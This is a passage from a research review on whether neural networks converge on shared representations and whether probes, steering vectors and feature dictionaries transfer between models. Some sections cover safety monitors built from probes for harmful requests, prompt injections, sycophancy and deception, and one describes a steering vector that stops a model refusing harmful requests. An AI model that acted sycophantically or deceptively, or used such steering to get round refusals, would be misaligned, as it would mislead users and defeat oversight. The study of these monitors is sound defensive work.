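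These disputes arise partly because "converge" has no fixed meaning. Yao and colleagues extend their point about permitted transformations to the platonic hypothesis. If convergence means equal distances, networks with different widths and objectives will rarely converge, but a looser standard may be too easy to meet. The answer also depends on the inputs, since two networks can agree on Wikipedia images and differ on other material.

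### What happens with millions of inputs

The agreement that remained after calibration was measured on the nearest 1% of a small pool, so it reflects fairly broad groups. When Koepke and colleagues searched a much larger pool, agreement between DINOv2 and a language model on the ten nearest neighbours fell to almost zero.

In a pool of a million inputs, stronger language models also no longer agreed with DINOv2 noticeably more than weaker ones did on the ten nearest neighbours. They did agree more on the nearest 1%, which in that pool is 10,000 inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes the falling scores at least partly to the test measuring shorter distances, because the ten nearest inputs are much closer together in a larger pool. This is compatible with the critique, since a single shared representation would have to match at short distances too.

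Two models of the same modality agreed much more often. In pools of up to a million captions, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes gave the same nearest neighbour about 60% of the time. Two sizes of DINOv2 did so 35 to 45% of the time. Models from the same family should be unusually similar, but agreement between DINOv2 and CLIP also remained far more stable than agreement between images and text. So the difficulty of matching fine distinctions across modalities is little reason to doubt that two language models could match.

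Koepke and colleagues studied what images and text share, using ImageNet photographs with captions of up to 500 words. They ranked all distances between inputs within each model, then correlated the rankings for each pair of models. By this measure, vision and language models agreed only 51–58% as much as two good vision models did. By CKA, the figure was 83–92%.

The difference arises because CKA gives most weight to a few dominant directions. Using only the three directions in which each model's activations varied most gave a correlation of 0.75 between the rankings. Using all the directions gave 0.55. Models of the same modality still agreed when the directions with less variation were included, so those directions were not just noise. Vision models organise fine details consistently with one another, as do language models, but the two groups organise them differently.

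More detailed captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, where it was still well below the level for two models of the same modality. This suggests that missing information does not fully explain the gap. Koepke and colleagues compare the result to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of an Umwelt, the perceptual world specific to each species. Their own comparison is also limited because mKNN assumes a one-to-one match, which partly explains why the score fell when they paired several captions with one image.

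They also checked whether newer language models continued the trend from 2024. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, models stronger than those in the original study did not continue it. The old trend line predicted their agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than assuming the average for every model. The trend partly continued on measures closer to next-word prediction. Using the same vision model throughout may have limited how far agreement could rise, although larger versions of DINOv2 gave a similar result.

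### A test of modality, not of architecture

Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues used the same 204 pairs, which match each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models. All 29 models are transformers, as were the vision models in the original comparison with language models. These experiments test whether a network trained on images converges with one trained on text, but not whether a transformer converges with a recurrent or convolutional network.

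A suitable test would train both architectures on the same data and objective, increase their capability, and check whether their representations become more similar. Wang and colleagues compared Pythia and Mamba under matched data and objectives and found many shared features, but they tested only one model size. Their result is therefore evidence that the two architectures learn similar representations, but it doesn't show whether the similarity grows with capability.

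Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, come closer by varying part of the architecture. A world model predicts an environment's next state from its current state and an action. The researchers built several for tasks such as moving through a maze or handling a rope. Each had a frozen image encoder, usually a vision transformer but in one case a small ResNet, followed by a transformer trained to make the predictions. They used mKNN to compare these predictors with the predictor of a reference model built on DINOv2.

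As training progressed, the predictors with other transformer encoders generally became more like the reference, but the predictor with the ResNet encoder remained much less similar in all five environments. The hypothesis only concerns capable networks, so poor performance could explain the difference in the object-pushing task, where the ResNet version succeeded in just 26% of trials, compared with 68–90% for the others. Poor performance seems less likely to explain the difference in the maze, where the ResNet version succeeded in 76% of trials, slightly more than three of the DINOv2 versions, and was still the least similar.

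This suggests that an encoder's architecture can have a lasting effect even on a network that learns from its output. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single small ResNet. The experiment also used only transformer predictors, so it does not show what a recurrent predictor would have learned.

### Similar representations, different reasoning

Models could represent a question similarly and still compute the answer differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave language models from eight families 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They grouped the problems by how many of 14 models solved them, and compared the models' activations at the last token of each problem.

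The models were more alike on hard problems, which most of them got wrong, than on easy ones (average CKA 0.897 versus 0.830). If models become alike by representing reality correctly, they would probably be more alike on the easy problems. Mathematics did show that pattern, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to use similar methods, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

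The CKA values themselves mean little, because even unrelated activations could score highly with only about 200 problems per group, thousands of activation dimensions and no calibration. The difference between hard and easy problems is more credible because it also appeared in nearest-neighbour agreement (0.645 and 0.584), which has a very low chance level here.

A larger difference appeared between stages of processing. Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models read a problem in similar ways but produce their answers differently. The size of the gap is uncertain, because a few very large activations can lower CKA drastically, and elsewhere the study gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to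 reconcile with 0.274.

They also tested whether a shared signal affects the answers. A probe trained to predict whether one model's answers were correct was right about another model's answers 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probe relied on changed only 1.5% of answers in a test limited to five problems, and 5.5% in a larger one. The signal that models share about their own correctness therefore seems weak and largely unused.

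Untrained copies of the models were more alike than the trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 versus 0.612. Neighbour agreement showed the same pattern, so model width can't fully explain it. Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity comes from the shared transformer design, and that training makes models less alike. The inputs may also contribute. An untrained transformer roughly averages random vectors for the words in a text, so texts with many words in common should be close together in any such network. This might explain why Cárdenas Piepereit, who compared single words and short phrases, found much less neighbour agreement in untrained models than in trained ones.

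None of this contradicts the claim that representations of inputs converge, and Usama and Chang say they are limiting the hypothesis, not refuting it. But this evidence does count against Huh and colleagues' suggestion that larger models may make fewer false statements if they converge on an accurate model of reality. Models that agree most where they are wrong may share their mistakes, so agreement between them is poor evidence that either is right.

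### Does similar organisation determine what is represented?

Even perfect agreement between two networks' representations might not show what they represent. Suppose most photographs of wolves in a training set also show snow. Two networks might group these photographs because both detect wolves or because both detect snow, and their similarity score could be the same either way.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, relate this to a problem the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. A brain state that usually occurs when someone sees a dog may also occur when they see a horse in poor light. Correlation alone can't determine whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, or represents "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and is always right. Similarity scores also rely on correlations, so they can show that two networks organise inputs alike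 without showing what either represents.

Landau and Keren think the calibration results show that this worry has practical consequences, because larger models offer more opportunities for accidental agreement. But accidental agreement is a different problem from two networks both grouping wolves by snow. Shuffling removes agreement that arises by chance, but calibration would not remove the agreement between those two networks, because it is real.

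Other critics object to the idea that networks converge on reality itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the events in the idealised world are not a representation, so representations could not converge to them. *Reality and Practice* accepts that networks are becoming alike but argues that nothing in the mathematics requires a platonic reality. The idealised networks share a table of co-occurrences, which depend partly on human habits that change over time, such as what people choose to photograph and how they describe it.

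A modest reading of the hypothesis avoids most of these objections. Huh and colleagues allow that an "event" may be only a label that links an image to its caption. Networks would then be converging on shared statistics, whatever the source of those statistics. Landau and Keren accept that this reading is possible. They criticize the stronger one, which Huh and colleagues encourage by comparing convergence between networks to the way successful scientific theories may approach the truth.

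Even on the modest reading, it is unclear whether a network represents wolves or snow. Theories that tie a state's meaning to its function answer this best. The philosopher Ruth Millikan based function on evolution, which neural networks lack, but Nicholas Shea argues that learning can also give a state a function. On this view, what a state represents depends on how later layers use it and how that use contributes to success. Researchers can investigate this by strengthening the relevant direction and checking whether the model starts to describe wolves or snow. Landau and Keren likewise recommend studying the causal role of activations.

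Networks might also share a concept that people don't have. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that convergence between models does not imply that humans can interpret what they converge on. Fitting a probe requires labelled examples, so researchers could not build one for a concept nobody had identified, even if every capable network represented it the same way.

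## Can a probe or steering vector made on one model be used on another?

Probes often work on another model after a simple conversion. They lose little accuracy if they detect a property of the input, such as whether a request is harmful, but they are less reliable at predicting how the new model will behave. Converted steering vectors usually have some of the intended effect, though less than vectors made on the new model. Nearly all of this evidence comes from transformers, but two studies included a partly recurrent model, and conversion worked about as well for it as for the others.

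### Converting a direction

Researchers convert a direction from model A for use in model B in four steps:

1. Run both models on the same neutral sentences, which need no labels, and record each model's activations at a similar depth.
2. Fit a map that predicts one model's activations from the other's.
3. Send the probe or steering vector through the map.
4. Use the result on model B, and compare it with a probe or vector made on B itself.

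For probes, the comparison in step 4 usually takes the form

retention = (transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (native AUROC − 0.5)

where the native probe is the one made on model B. Subtracting 0.5 removes what guessing would achieve.

The map from A to B has the form h_B ≈ M h_A + b. Yao and colleagues' rule for converting probes uses the inverse of M, which doesn't exist if the models have different widths. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) therefore fit a second map in the reverse direction, h_A ≈ N h_B + c, and derive separate rules for converting probes and steering vectors.

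A steering vector v is a change in model A's activations. If h_A becomes h_A + v, the predicted activation in B changes from M h_A + b to M h_A + M v + b. The difference is M v, so a steering vector is transferred from A to B by multiplying it by M, the matrix in the forward map.

A probe is a way of computing a score. On model B only h_B is available, so the calculation has to start there and go back to A:

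w·h_A ≈ w·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c

The converted probe is therefore Nᵀw, the original weights multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map. The constant w·c shifts all scores equally and doesn't affect AUROC. (For a sparse autoencoder, the dictionary directions follow the steering rule and the encoder weights follow the probe rule.)

Using the wrong rule can make a transferred probe or steering vector nearly useless. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes into Gemma-3-12B with the steering rule, retention was between −10% and 17%, compared with 86–91% under the correct rule. Steering vectors transferred from Gemma with the probe rule had at most 7% of the effect of the target model's own vector, compared with 62–81% under the correct rule. Probes transferred between the other models lost much less when the wrong rule was used. Gemma's activations probably vary far more in some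 directions than in others, which is when the two rules differ most.

The two rules coincide if the map is a rotation Q, because the reverse map is then Qᵀ and its transpose is Q again. To find the best rotation, researchers subtract the averages from both activation matrices, multiply the matrices together and take the singular value decomposition:

BᵀA = UΣVᵀ,  Q = UVᵀ

A and B have one row per sentence. Dropping Σ removes the stretching and leaves the rotation. If the widths differ, Q rotates only the directions it can match and discards the rest.

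### Probes for properties of the input

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) tested probes carried over between six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, each with 4 to 12 billion parameters, for a total of 30 ordered pairs. For each pair, they fitted a rotation between the two models' activations on 600 sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset, taking the activations from 60% of the way through each model. They then used the rotation to convert mean-shift probes, whose weights are a difference of means.

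One of the tests was XSTest, where a probe has to tell unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The median AUROC was 0.97 for converted probes and 0.98 for native ones:

retention = (0.97 − 0.5) / (0.98 − 0.5) = 0.47 / 0.48 ≈ 98%

The table gives medians for the first 12 pairs. The retention column is a median over pairs, so it differs slightly from retention calculated from the rounded AUROCs.

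| What the probe detects | Converted AUROC | Native AUROC | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (hh-rlhf) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 99.5% |
| Unsafe requests (XSTest) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 98.8% |
| Hard mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 0.78 | 0.79 | 94.6% |
| True answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.82 | 0.87 | 85.6% |

The other 18 pairs, all involving Llama or OLMo, gave similar results, with retention between 87% and 99%. The TruthfulQA figure somewhat overstates retention because it is measured against a native mean-shift probe, and a native logistic-regression probe does better on that task. Retention is 74% when measured against the logistic probe.

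For a monitor, AUROC matters less than how many unsafe requests it catches at an acceptable rate of false alarms. With the threshold set so that 5% of safe XSTest requests triggered an alarm, converted mean-shift probes caught 81% of the unsafe ones and native probes caught 86%. Setting this threshold required safe requests of the same kind. When Alpman and Altun instead used harmless prompts from another dataset, converted probes flagged 31% of safe requests and native probes flagged 27%, so the conversion was not the main cause of the false alarms.

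Converting a probe for use on another model saves little labelling. Converted probes performed about as well as probes trained directly on the new model with at most 4 labelled examples for XSTest, 19 for harmful requests, 21 for TruthfulQA and 57 for MATH-500. Alpman and Altun therefore recommend retraining on the new model whenever the original labelled texts are available. Conversion is mainly useful when those texts have been deleted, are confidential or belong to another company.

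The choice of neutral sentences also affects how well converted probes work. In one test, probes had to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack a model, in a dataset phrased differently from their training data. Replacing the 600 neutral sentences with a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and non-English text raised the converted probes' AUROC from 0.78 to 0.89. This mixture worked better than 5,000 sentences of the original kind.

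### Why a closer fit can give a worse probe

Alpman and Altun found that maps more flexible than a rotation predict the target's activations better but convert probes less well. With 20,000 sentences, ridge regression, which fits an unrestricted matrix M but penalises large entries, explained 66% of the variance in held-out activations, compared with 41% for a rotation with one overall scaling factor. But the average AUROC of converted probes over the four tasks was 0.87 with ridge regression and 0.89 with the rotation. Small neural networks and other flexible maps also fitted the activations better than the rotation and transferred probes less well.

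The reason is that regression shrinks whatever it can't predict confidently. In the simplest case, where two models have identical activations, ridge regression with penalty λ multiplies a direction whose total squared variation is s by

s / (s + λ)

With λ = 10, a direction with s = 100 keeps 91% of its size, while one with s = 1 keeps only 9%. Shrinking the second direction hardly affects the overall fit, because it accounts for about 1% of the variation. But a probe that gave both directions equal weight now hardly depends on the second one, whereas a rotation would leave both weights unchanged.

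Similarly, in the real models, the quarter of directions with the most variation contained 97% of the variance in neutral text, but 20% of the TruthfulQA probe and 40% of the MATH-500 probe lay outside it. Ridge regression kept 88% of the size of directions in the top quarter but only 12% in the bottom quarter. Such a map could shrink the low-variance direction in the seven-input example, which a probe needed even though it barely affected CKA.

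However, a rotation can't align a direction that the models don't share. High-variance directions matched better across models than low-variance ones for every pair and task. This explains why the simple mean-shift probes transferred best. Logistic regression gives more weight to low-variance directions that happen to separate the training examples, and these often have no counterpart in another model. On XSTest, converted logistic probes had an AUROC of only 0.91 and caught 51% of unsafe requests at the same false-alarm rate.

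In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, ridge regression converted probes about as well as a rotation in 10 of 12 cases. It did clearly better in the other two, which converted sentiment probes for use on Gemma-3-12B (86% and 91% retention, compared with 57% and 76% for the rotation). The best map may therefore depend on the models and on how researchers scale the activations first.

A converted probe can also work without closely resembling the native one. On MATH-500, the two were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.13, but retention was still around 95%. They may pick up different signs that a problem is hard. Good transfer is therefore evidence that the target model has usable information in the mapped direction, but not that both models represent difficulty along the same direction.

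### A partly recurrent target

One of the six models, Qwen3.5-9B, is a hybrid that alternates attention with Gated DeltaNet, a type of recurrent layer. Results are available for each target model, so the hybrid can be compared with the five pure transformers. The table covers probes transferred to each model from other model families, which for the hybrid are all transformers. The retention figures are calculated from the AUROCs.

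| Task | Converted AUROC in the hybrid | Native AUROC in the hybrid | Retention in the hybrid | Retention in the five transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.979 | 0.984 | 99% | 98–101% |
| XSTest | 0.961 | 0.978 | 96% | 96–98% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.852 | 0.875 | 94% | 78–91% |
| MATH-500 | 0.770 | 0.774 | 99% | 86–100% |

Probes transferred to the hybrid as well as they did to the transformers, and on TruthfulQA it was the best target. This is encouraging evidence that replacing some attention layers with recurrent ones doesn't prevent transfer. But the hybrid is only one model, it still has attention layers, and the probes read its residual stream, not its recurrent state.

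### Probes that predict behaviour

Whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on which model reads it. Many safety-relevant labels do depend on the model, including sycophancy, which Alpman and Altun defined as changing an answer to match the user's stated view. They tested four of the models, giving 12 pairs, on prompts about 32 claims. The AUROC of logistic probes fell from 0.82 for native probes to 0.62 for converted ones:

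retention = (0.62 − 0.5) / (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.12 / 0.32 ≈ 38%

Mean-shift probes fell from 0.78 to 0.71, a retention of 75%.

Part of this loss arises because the models give in to users on different prompts, not because of the map. To measure this part, Alpman and Altun ran each probe on the model it came from but scored it against the other model's behaviour. The average AUROC of the logistic probes fell from 0.82 to 0.70 without conversion, and to 0.62 with it. For mean-shift probes, most of the loss came from the conversion.

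However, when the user's view contradicted both models' own answers, the models agreed on whether to give in only 70% of the time. This disagreement explained nearly all the loss for mean-shift probes. Even a perfect map would not help, because a probe that accurately predicts when model A will give in is still wrong about model B whenever the two behave differently. Researchers therefore need examples of a new model's behaviour to predict it.

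*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports better results for a deception probe, but in a setting where the prompt largely determines the behaviour. Three small models from different families answered factual questions either honestly or while playing a game that required a false answer. To compare the models, Nyoma replaced each activation with its cosine similarities to the same model's activations for 48 fixed prompts. This gave every model 48 numbers per input, so Nyoma didn't need to fit a map between models. Probes trained on one family had an average AUROC of 0.93 on the others, and 0.82 when the second family also received a different kind of instruction to deceive.

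The prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest questions, so a probe could have detected length rather than lying. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, probes still transferred well between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2, with AUROCs of 0.87–0.90. But transfer involving Phi-3 got much worse. From Qwen2.5 to Phi-3, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning the probe almost always ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The padding itself affected Phi-3 unusually strongly, so it is unclear whether the original result depended on length.

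Even the successful transfers are weak evidence that the probes detect deception. All the lies followed an instruction to deceive or play a fictional game, so a probe that only detected such instructions would also score well. The second format makes it less likely that the probes only learned particular wording, but its prompts also instructed the model to make someone believe something false. If a model deceived for its own reasons, there would be no such instruction for a probe to detect.

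### Steering vectors lose more

Sadeghi and Becker directly compared probes and steering vectors by moving both between Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B. They fitted the maps between models on 12,800 neutral texts and tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. They measured the steering effect for truthfulness by how much a vector raised the probability of the true answer relative to the best false one, and for sentiment by the shift from negative to positive words.

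Increasing a steering vector's strength can always produce a larger effect, so the researchers compared vectors at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The table shows how much of the native probe's above-chance AUROC and the native steering vector's effect remained after conversion.

| From → to | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
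|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |

Probes kept 81–91%, and steering kept less than the probe in 11 of the 12 cases. But before running the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker had defined strong sharing as above 80% and weak sharing as below 50%. By those criteria, nine cases were inconclusive, two showed strong sharing of both tools, and only one showed strong sharing of the probe but weak sharing of the steering vector. The 12 cases also come from three models, so they are not independent.

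The gap arises partly because AUROC can't exceed 1. Suppose a native probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and its scores follow a bell curve in each class, with the two averages 2.66 standard deviations apart. If conversion reduces this separation by a third, the AUROC is still 0.895, which retains 84% of the probe's original margin above chance (0.5). Probes kept 65–79% of their separation, which was more than steering retained in 9 of the 12 cases. The difference looks real for truthfulness, where it held in all six cases, but doubtful for sentiment.

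Steering is likely to be harder to transfer than probing because it also requires causal agreement between the models, and because small mismatches can grow in later layers, as in Mai and colleagues' stitched vision models. The maps here explained 48–70% of the variance in neutral text but only 13–47% in texts about truthfulness and sentiment, so better maps might preserve more of the steering effect.

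Good probes also often make poor steering vectors within a single model. The best truthfulness probes had 21–64% of the steering effect of the mean difference for the same level of side effects. Adding Nyoma's deception direction never produced a plausible lie in eight attempts, and subtracting it never restored the truth. A steering vector that fails after conversion may therefore have failed on the original model too, so researchers can test it there before attributing the failure to the map.

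Steering vectors also transferred no worse when one of the models was the hybrid, Qwen. For both concepts, the two highest steering figures were for vectors transferred into Qwen. Vectors transferred from Qwen into the two transformers did about as well as vectors transferred between the transformers.

### Transfer within a model family

The best results for steering come from models of different sizes in one family. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They then used the difference between ordinary and harmful requests to make a steering vector that can stop a model refusing the harmful ones. Converted in either direction, the vector had much the same effect as one made on the target model. Steering on multiple-choice questions about the model's own behaviour gave similar results for most tasks.

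These models share a developer, a design and a tokenizer, so this is an easy case. The refusal test was also small, with 15 responses at each steering strength. Bello and colleagues note that concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues reported mixed or negative results for similar maps. Bello and colleagues also added the map's constant b to every steering vector, although the derivation above shows that it should cancel. This shifts every vector by the same amount, whatever behaviour it targets, and could distort the results if b is large.

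In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a map between language models without running them on any text. A language model has an unembedding vector for each token, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector with the final activation. The angles between these vectors are mostly similar across models in the same family. Their method, Emb2Emb, uses least squares to fit a matrix from one model's unembedding vectors to the other's for 100,000 tokens, then applies the matrix to a steering vector. They reported successful transfers within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families, with vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy, refusal and toxicity.

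It is not obvious that a matrix fitted on unembedding vectors should work for converting steering vectors. An unembedding vector computes a score from an activation, as a probe does, so it should convert like a probe. A steering vector is added to an activation and generally converts by a different rule. The two rules agree if the models differ by a rotation, which preserves angles, so the similar angles in the two models may be why the method succeeds. The method also requires the two models to have the same tokens.

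### Replacing an activation outright

Cárdenas Piepereit went further than adding a vector and tried to transfer the whole activation for a question from one model to another. A small neural network learned to map activations between the middle layers of the two models. The first test checked whether the mapped activation for a new question was closer to the target model's activation for that question than to its activations for 19 other questions, so guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

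Accuracy was 45–50% for three pairs of models that process text from left to right (Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B, and Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B). It was 5%, equal to chance, from Qwen2-0.5B to the encoder of FLAN-T5, which processes text in both directions. All four models are transformers, so a map between two models can fail even when both are transformers. But only one pair failed, the test set was very small, and FLAN-T5 also differs from the others in its training objective.

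The second test gave the target model only the prompt "Answer:" and replaced its activation at the last token with the mapped one. If the transfer worked, the text the model wrote should relate to the original question. From Qwen2 to Phi-3, the text matched the right question in 23% of 30 trials, compared with none when the activation came from a different question. Neither transfer into Mistral-7B succeeded in any trial, even though the first test had gone at least as well for Mistral as for Phi-3. A map can therefore preserve enough information to identify a question and still produce an activation that the target's later layers can't use.

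The success was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the 30 trials used only ten questions. Replacing an entire activation is also more disruptive than adding a steering vector, so these results don't imply that steering would fail between the same models.

### The Jacobian lens

The maps described so far match activations. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, instead matched directions by their effects on the output. They used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues had introduced to study the internal states of Claude models.

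The lens measures how a small change to an activation affects what the model says. Suppose h_(ℓ,p) is the activation at layer ℓ and token p, and h_(L,q) is the final activation at the same or a later token q. The Jacobian matrix is

J_ℓ = average over texts and tokens p of Σ_(q≥p) ∂h_(L,q) / ∂h_(ℓ,p)

Adding a small vector δ at layer ℓ changes the final activations by about J_ℓ δ in total. The score of word t, which has unembedding vector u_t, then changes by about

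u_t·(J_ℓ δ) = (J_ℓᵀ u_t)·δ

The vector v_t = J_ℓᵀ u_t is therefore the direction at layer ℓ that most increases the model's tendency to output word t, now or later in the text. Researchers can compute such a vector for every word without labelled examples. The definition requires only derivatives, so it can also be applied to a recurrent state.

Murphy and Brostow first compared 23 transformer language models from five families. In late layers, the word vectors of models from different families had an average chance-corrected CKA of 0.78, which fell to 0.002 when the words were shuffled. Some of this agreement comes from the unembedding vectors themselves, since CKA was still 0.57 with trained unembeddings and random weights in all the layers.

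They then fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to convert the vectors of 300 other words. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, so they compared the side effects of each converted vector with those of the target model's own vector. At middle depth, the rank correlation was 0.78 with the rotation and 0.85 with the best linear map, which can also stretch the space, so stretching helped only a little.

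### From language to vision

A rotation can carry a vector from a language model into a vision model. Murphy and Brostow subtracted the vector for "dog" from the vector for "elephant" in the text-only Llama-3.1-8B, then rotated the result into Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. Adding it to the patches of a dog photograph made Qwen3-VL report an elephant. In tests that used two side-by-side pictures and vectors from four language models, 92% of attempts changed the answer for the steered half, and only for that half.

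Qwen3-VL learned from pictures paired with text, which could explain the match. A stricter test used 19 vision transformers trained only to sort ImageNet pictures into 1,000 numbered classes. A rotated vector from a language model multiplied the odds of the intended class relative to the other classes by about 20, and vectors from the classifiers had a similar effect on language models. The average effect was in the right direction for all 437 pairs of models.

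However, measured in log-odds, the effect was only 23% as large as that of the vision model's own vector, and 20% in the other direction. About two-thirds of the effect also applied to closely related classes. A vector for one breed of dog, for example, might mostly raise the scores of dogs in general. The intended class's score rose more than that of any close relative in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance.

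The method failed on DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from unlabeled images. Their activations resemble those of language models, but when Murphy and Brostow added a classifier on top, the directions that affected the classifier's output matched language models no better than those in networks with random layers did.

### Does a rotation conflict with weak agreement on distances?

The representations of vision and language models match after a rotation, but other studies find that they agree only weakly on distances. These findings may seem inconsistent because an exact rotation preserves every distance.

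The rotation's limited success largely resolves the conflict. Between language models and the ImageNet classifiers, the rotation recovered about 85% of the effect of the best linear map, but that map reached only 23–27% of the effect of the target's own vector. So a rotation can transfer most of what any linear map can, but most of the effect doesn't transfer. If effects were exactly proportional to the push along the target's own vector, 23% would correspond to an angle of about 77° between that vector and the rotated one, compared with an average of 90° for unrelated vectors. Such a loose match is compatible with large differences in distance.

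The agreement between language models is much closer, but Koepke and colleagues' results showed the same contrast.

The studies also compare different things. Murphy and Brostow use one vector for each word or class, averaged over many contexts, while the studies of distances use activations for individual pictures and captions. Two models could arrange the concepts of dog, wolf and boat similarly but differ in which of two dog photographs they place closer to a third. The large share of the steering effect that spreads to related classes is consistent with representations that match broadly but not in fine detail.

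The similarity between the language models' word vectors rose with model size up to about 1 billion parameters and then levelled off, so the result gives no new support to the claim that overall geometry keeps converging as models improve.

A rotation is still a natural form for the shared part. In the linear network that Braun and colleagues studied, the next layer could undo any invertible change to the hidden vectors. Most modern models, however, rescale each activation to a standard length before a block uses it. A rotation leaves an activation's length unchanged, but stretching some directions would change it by a different amount for each input, which the next block's weights could not undo. Murphy and Brostow prove that this rescaling makes the angles within each model meaningful. It doesn't explain why two separately trained models would have similar angles, and when the rescaling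 step was replaced in a small vision transformer, rotations still worked at least as well relative to the best linear map. Murphy and Brostow suggest that the models learn similar relations between concepts because they learn from the same world, but they haven't tested this.

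## Can one dictionary of features serve several architectures?

One dictionary of features can describe several transformer language models almost as accurately as a separate dictionary for each, and in one test it did nearly as well on a partly recurrent model. However, a dictionary trained on several models tends to favour the features they share, so it can miss features unique to one of them. Even two dictionaries trained on the same model often contain different features.

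A shared dictionary would save researchers from training a new SAE for every model and labeling thousands of features again. They have tried to get one by matching two finished dictionaries, converting a finished dictionary through a fitted map, and training a dictionary on several models at once.

### Two dictionaries for the same model

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M to measure how much they would differ. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose then paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the encoder weights e_i and the directions d_i both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the 32,768 features met this threshold. The 30% figure mentioned earlier comes from larger SAEs, with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B.

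Training more SAEs closed the gap only slowly. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap. SAEs that penalise the sum of the activations overlapped more than the newer TopK type, which keeps only the k largest activations for each input.

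This is strong evidence against a universal dictionary, meaning a complete list of the features models really use. If SAEs recovered such a list, two runs on one model would produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way of dividing up the activations. Their result also complicates comparisons between architectures, because a feature with no match in another model's dictionary may be missing only by chance.

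The features that recur across training runs seem to matter most. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and compared only the directions d_i. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most reappeared in almost all of them or almost none. Removing stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to superficial patterns such as fragments of words.

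As a group, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they are not just noise. For example, one SAE might have features along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might have features along (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). Both sets span the same three dimensions, but no feature in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so under the 0.7 rule they have no features in common.

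A shared dictionary is therefore more plausible for frequent, influential features than for rare ones. This is a problem for safety monitoring, which may depend on a feature that is almost never active in ordinary text.

### Matching two finished dictionaries

Lan, Torr and colleagues, in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, matched existing dictionaries and then tested whether the matched features had a similar arrangement:

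1. Pair each feature in one SAE with its most correlated feature in the other, as in the Pythia–Mamba comparison.
2. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and keep only those that share a keyword among their five most activating tokens.
3. Where several features have the same partner, discard those pairs too.
4. Compare the directions of the remaining pairs using SVCCA, and separately correlate the distances between features in one dictionary with the corresponding distances in the other.
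5. Repeat the comparison with random pairings to find the level expected by chance.

For the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. The correlation between distances was only 0.195, though still far above the 0.0004 expected by chance. A linear map therefore seems to relate the two dictionaries, but it changes many of the distances. Groups of features with related meanings also matched. For 24 features about emotions in two Pythia models, SVCCA was 0.83, compared with 0.15 when the pairs were shuffled.

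These scores cover only the pairs of features that passed the filters, typically about 20%. Requiring a common keyword also favours features that already appear to represent the same thing. The result is good evidence that two dictionaries contain a similarly arranged core of features, but it provides little evidence about the other 80% of pairs.

The models were also fairly similar, since all were transformers and each pair shared a tokenizer and a developer. The Pythia–Mamba comparison matched features between much more different architectures, but it did not test how the matched features were arranged.

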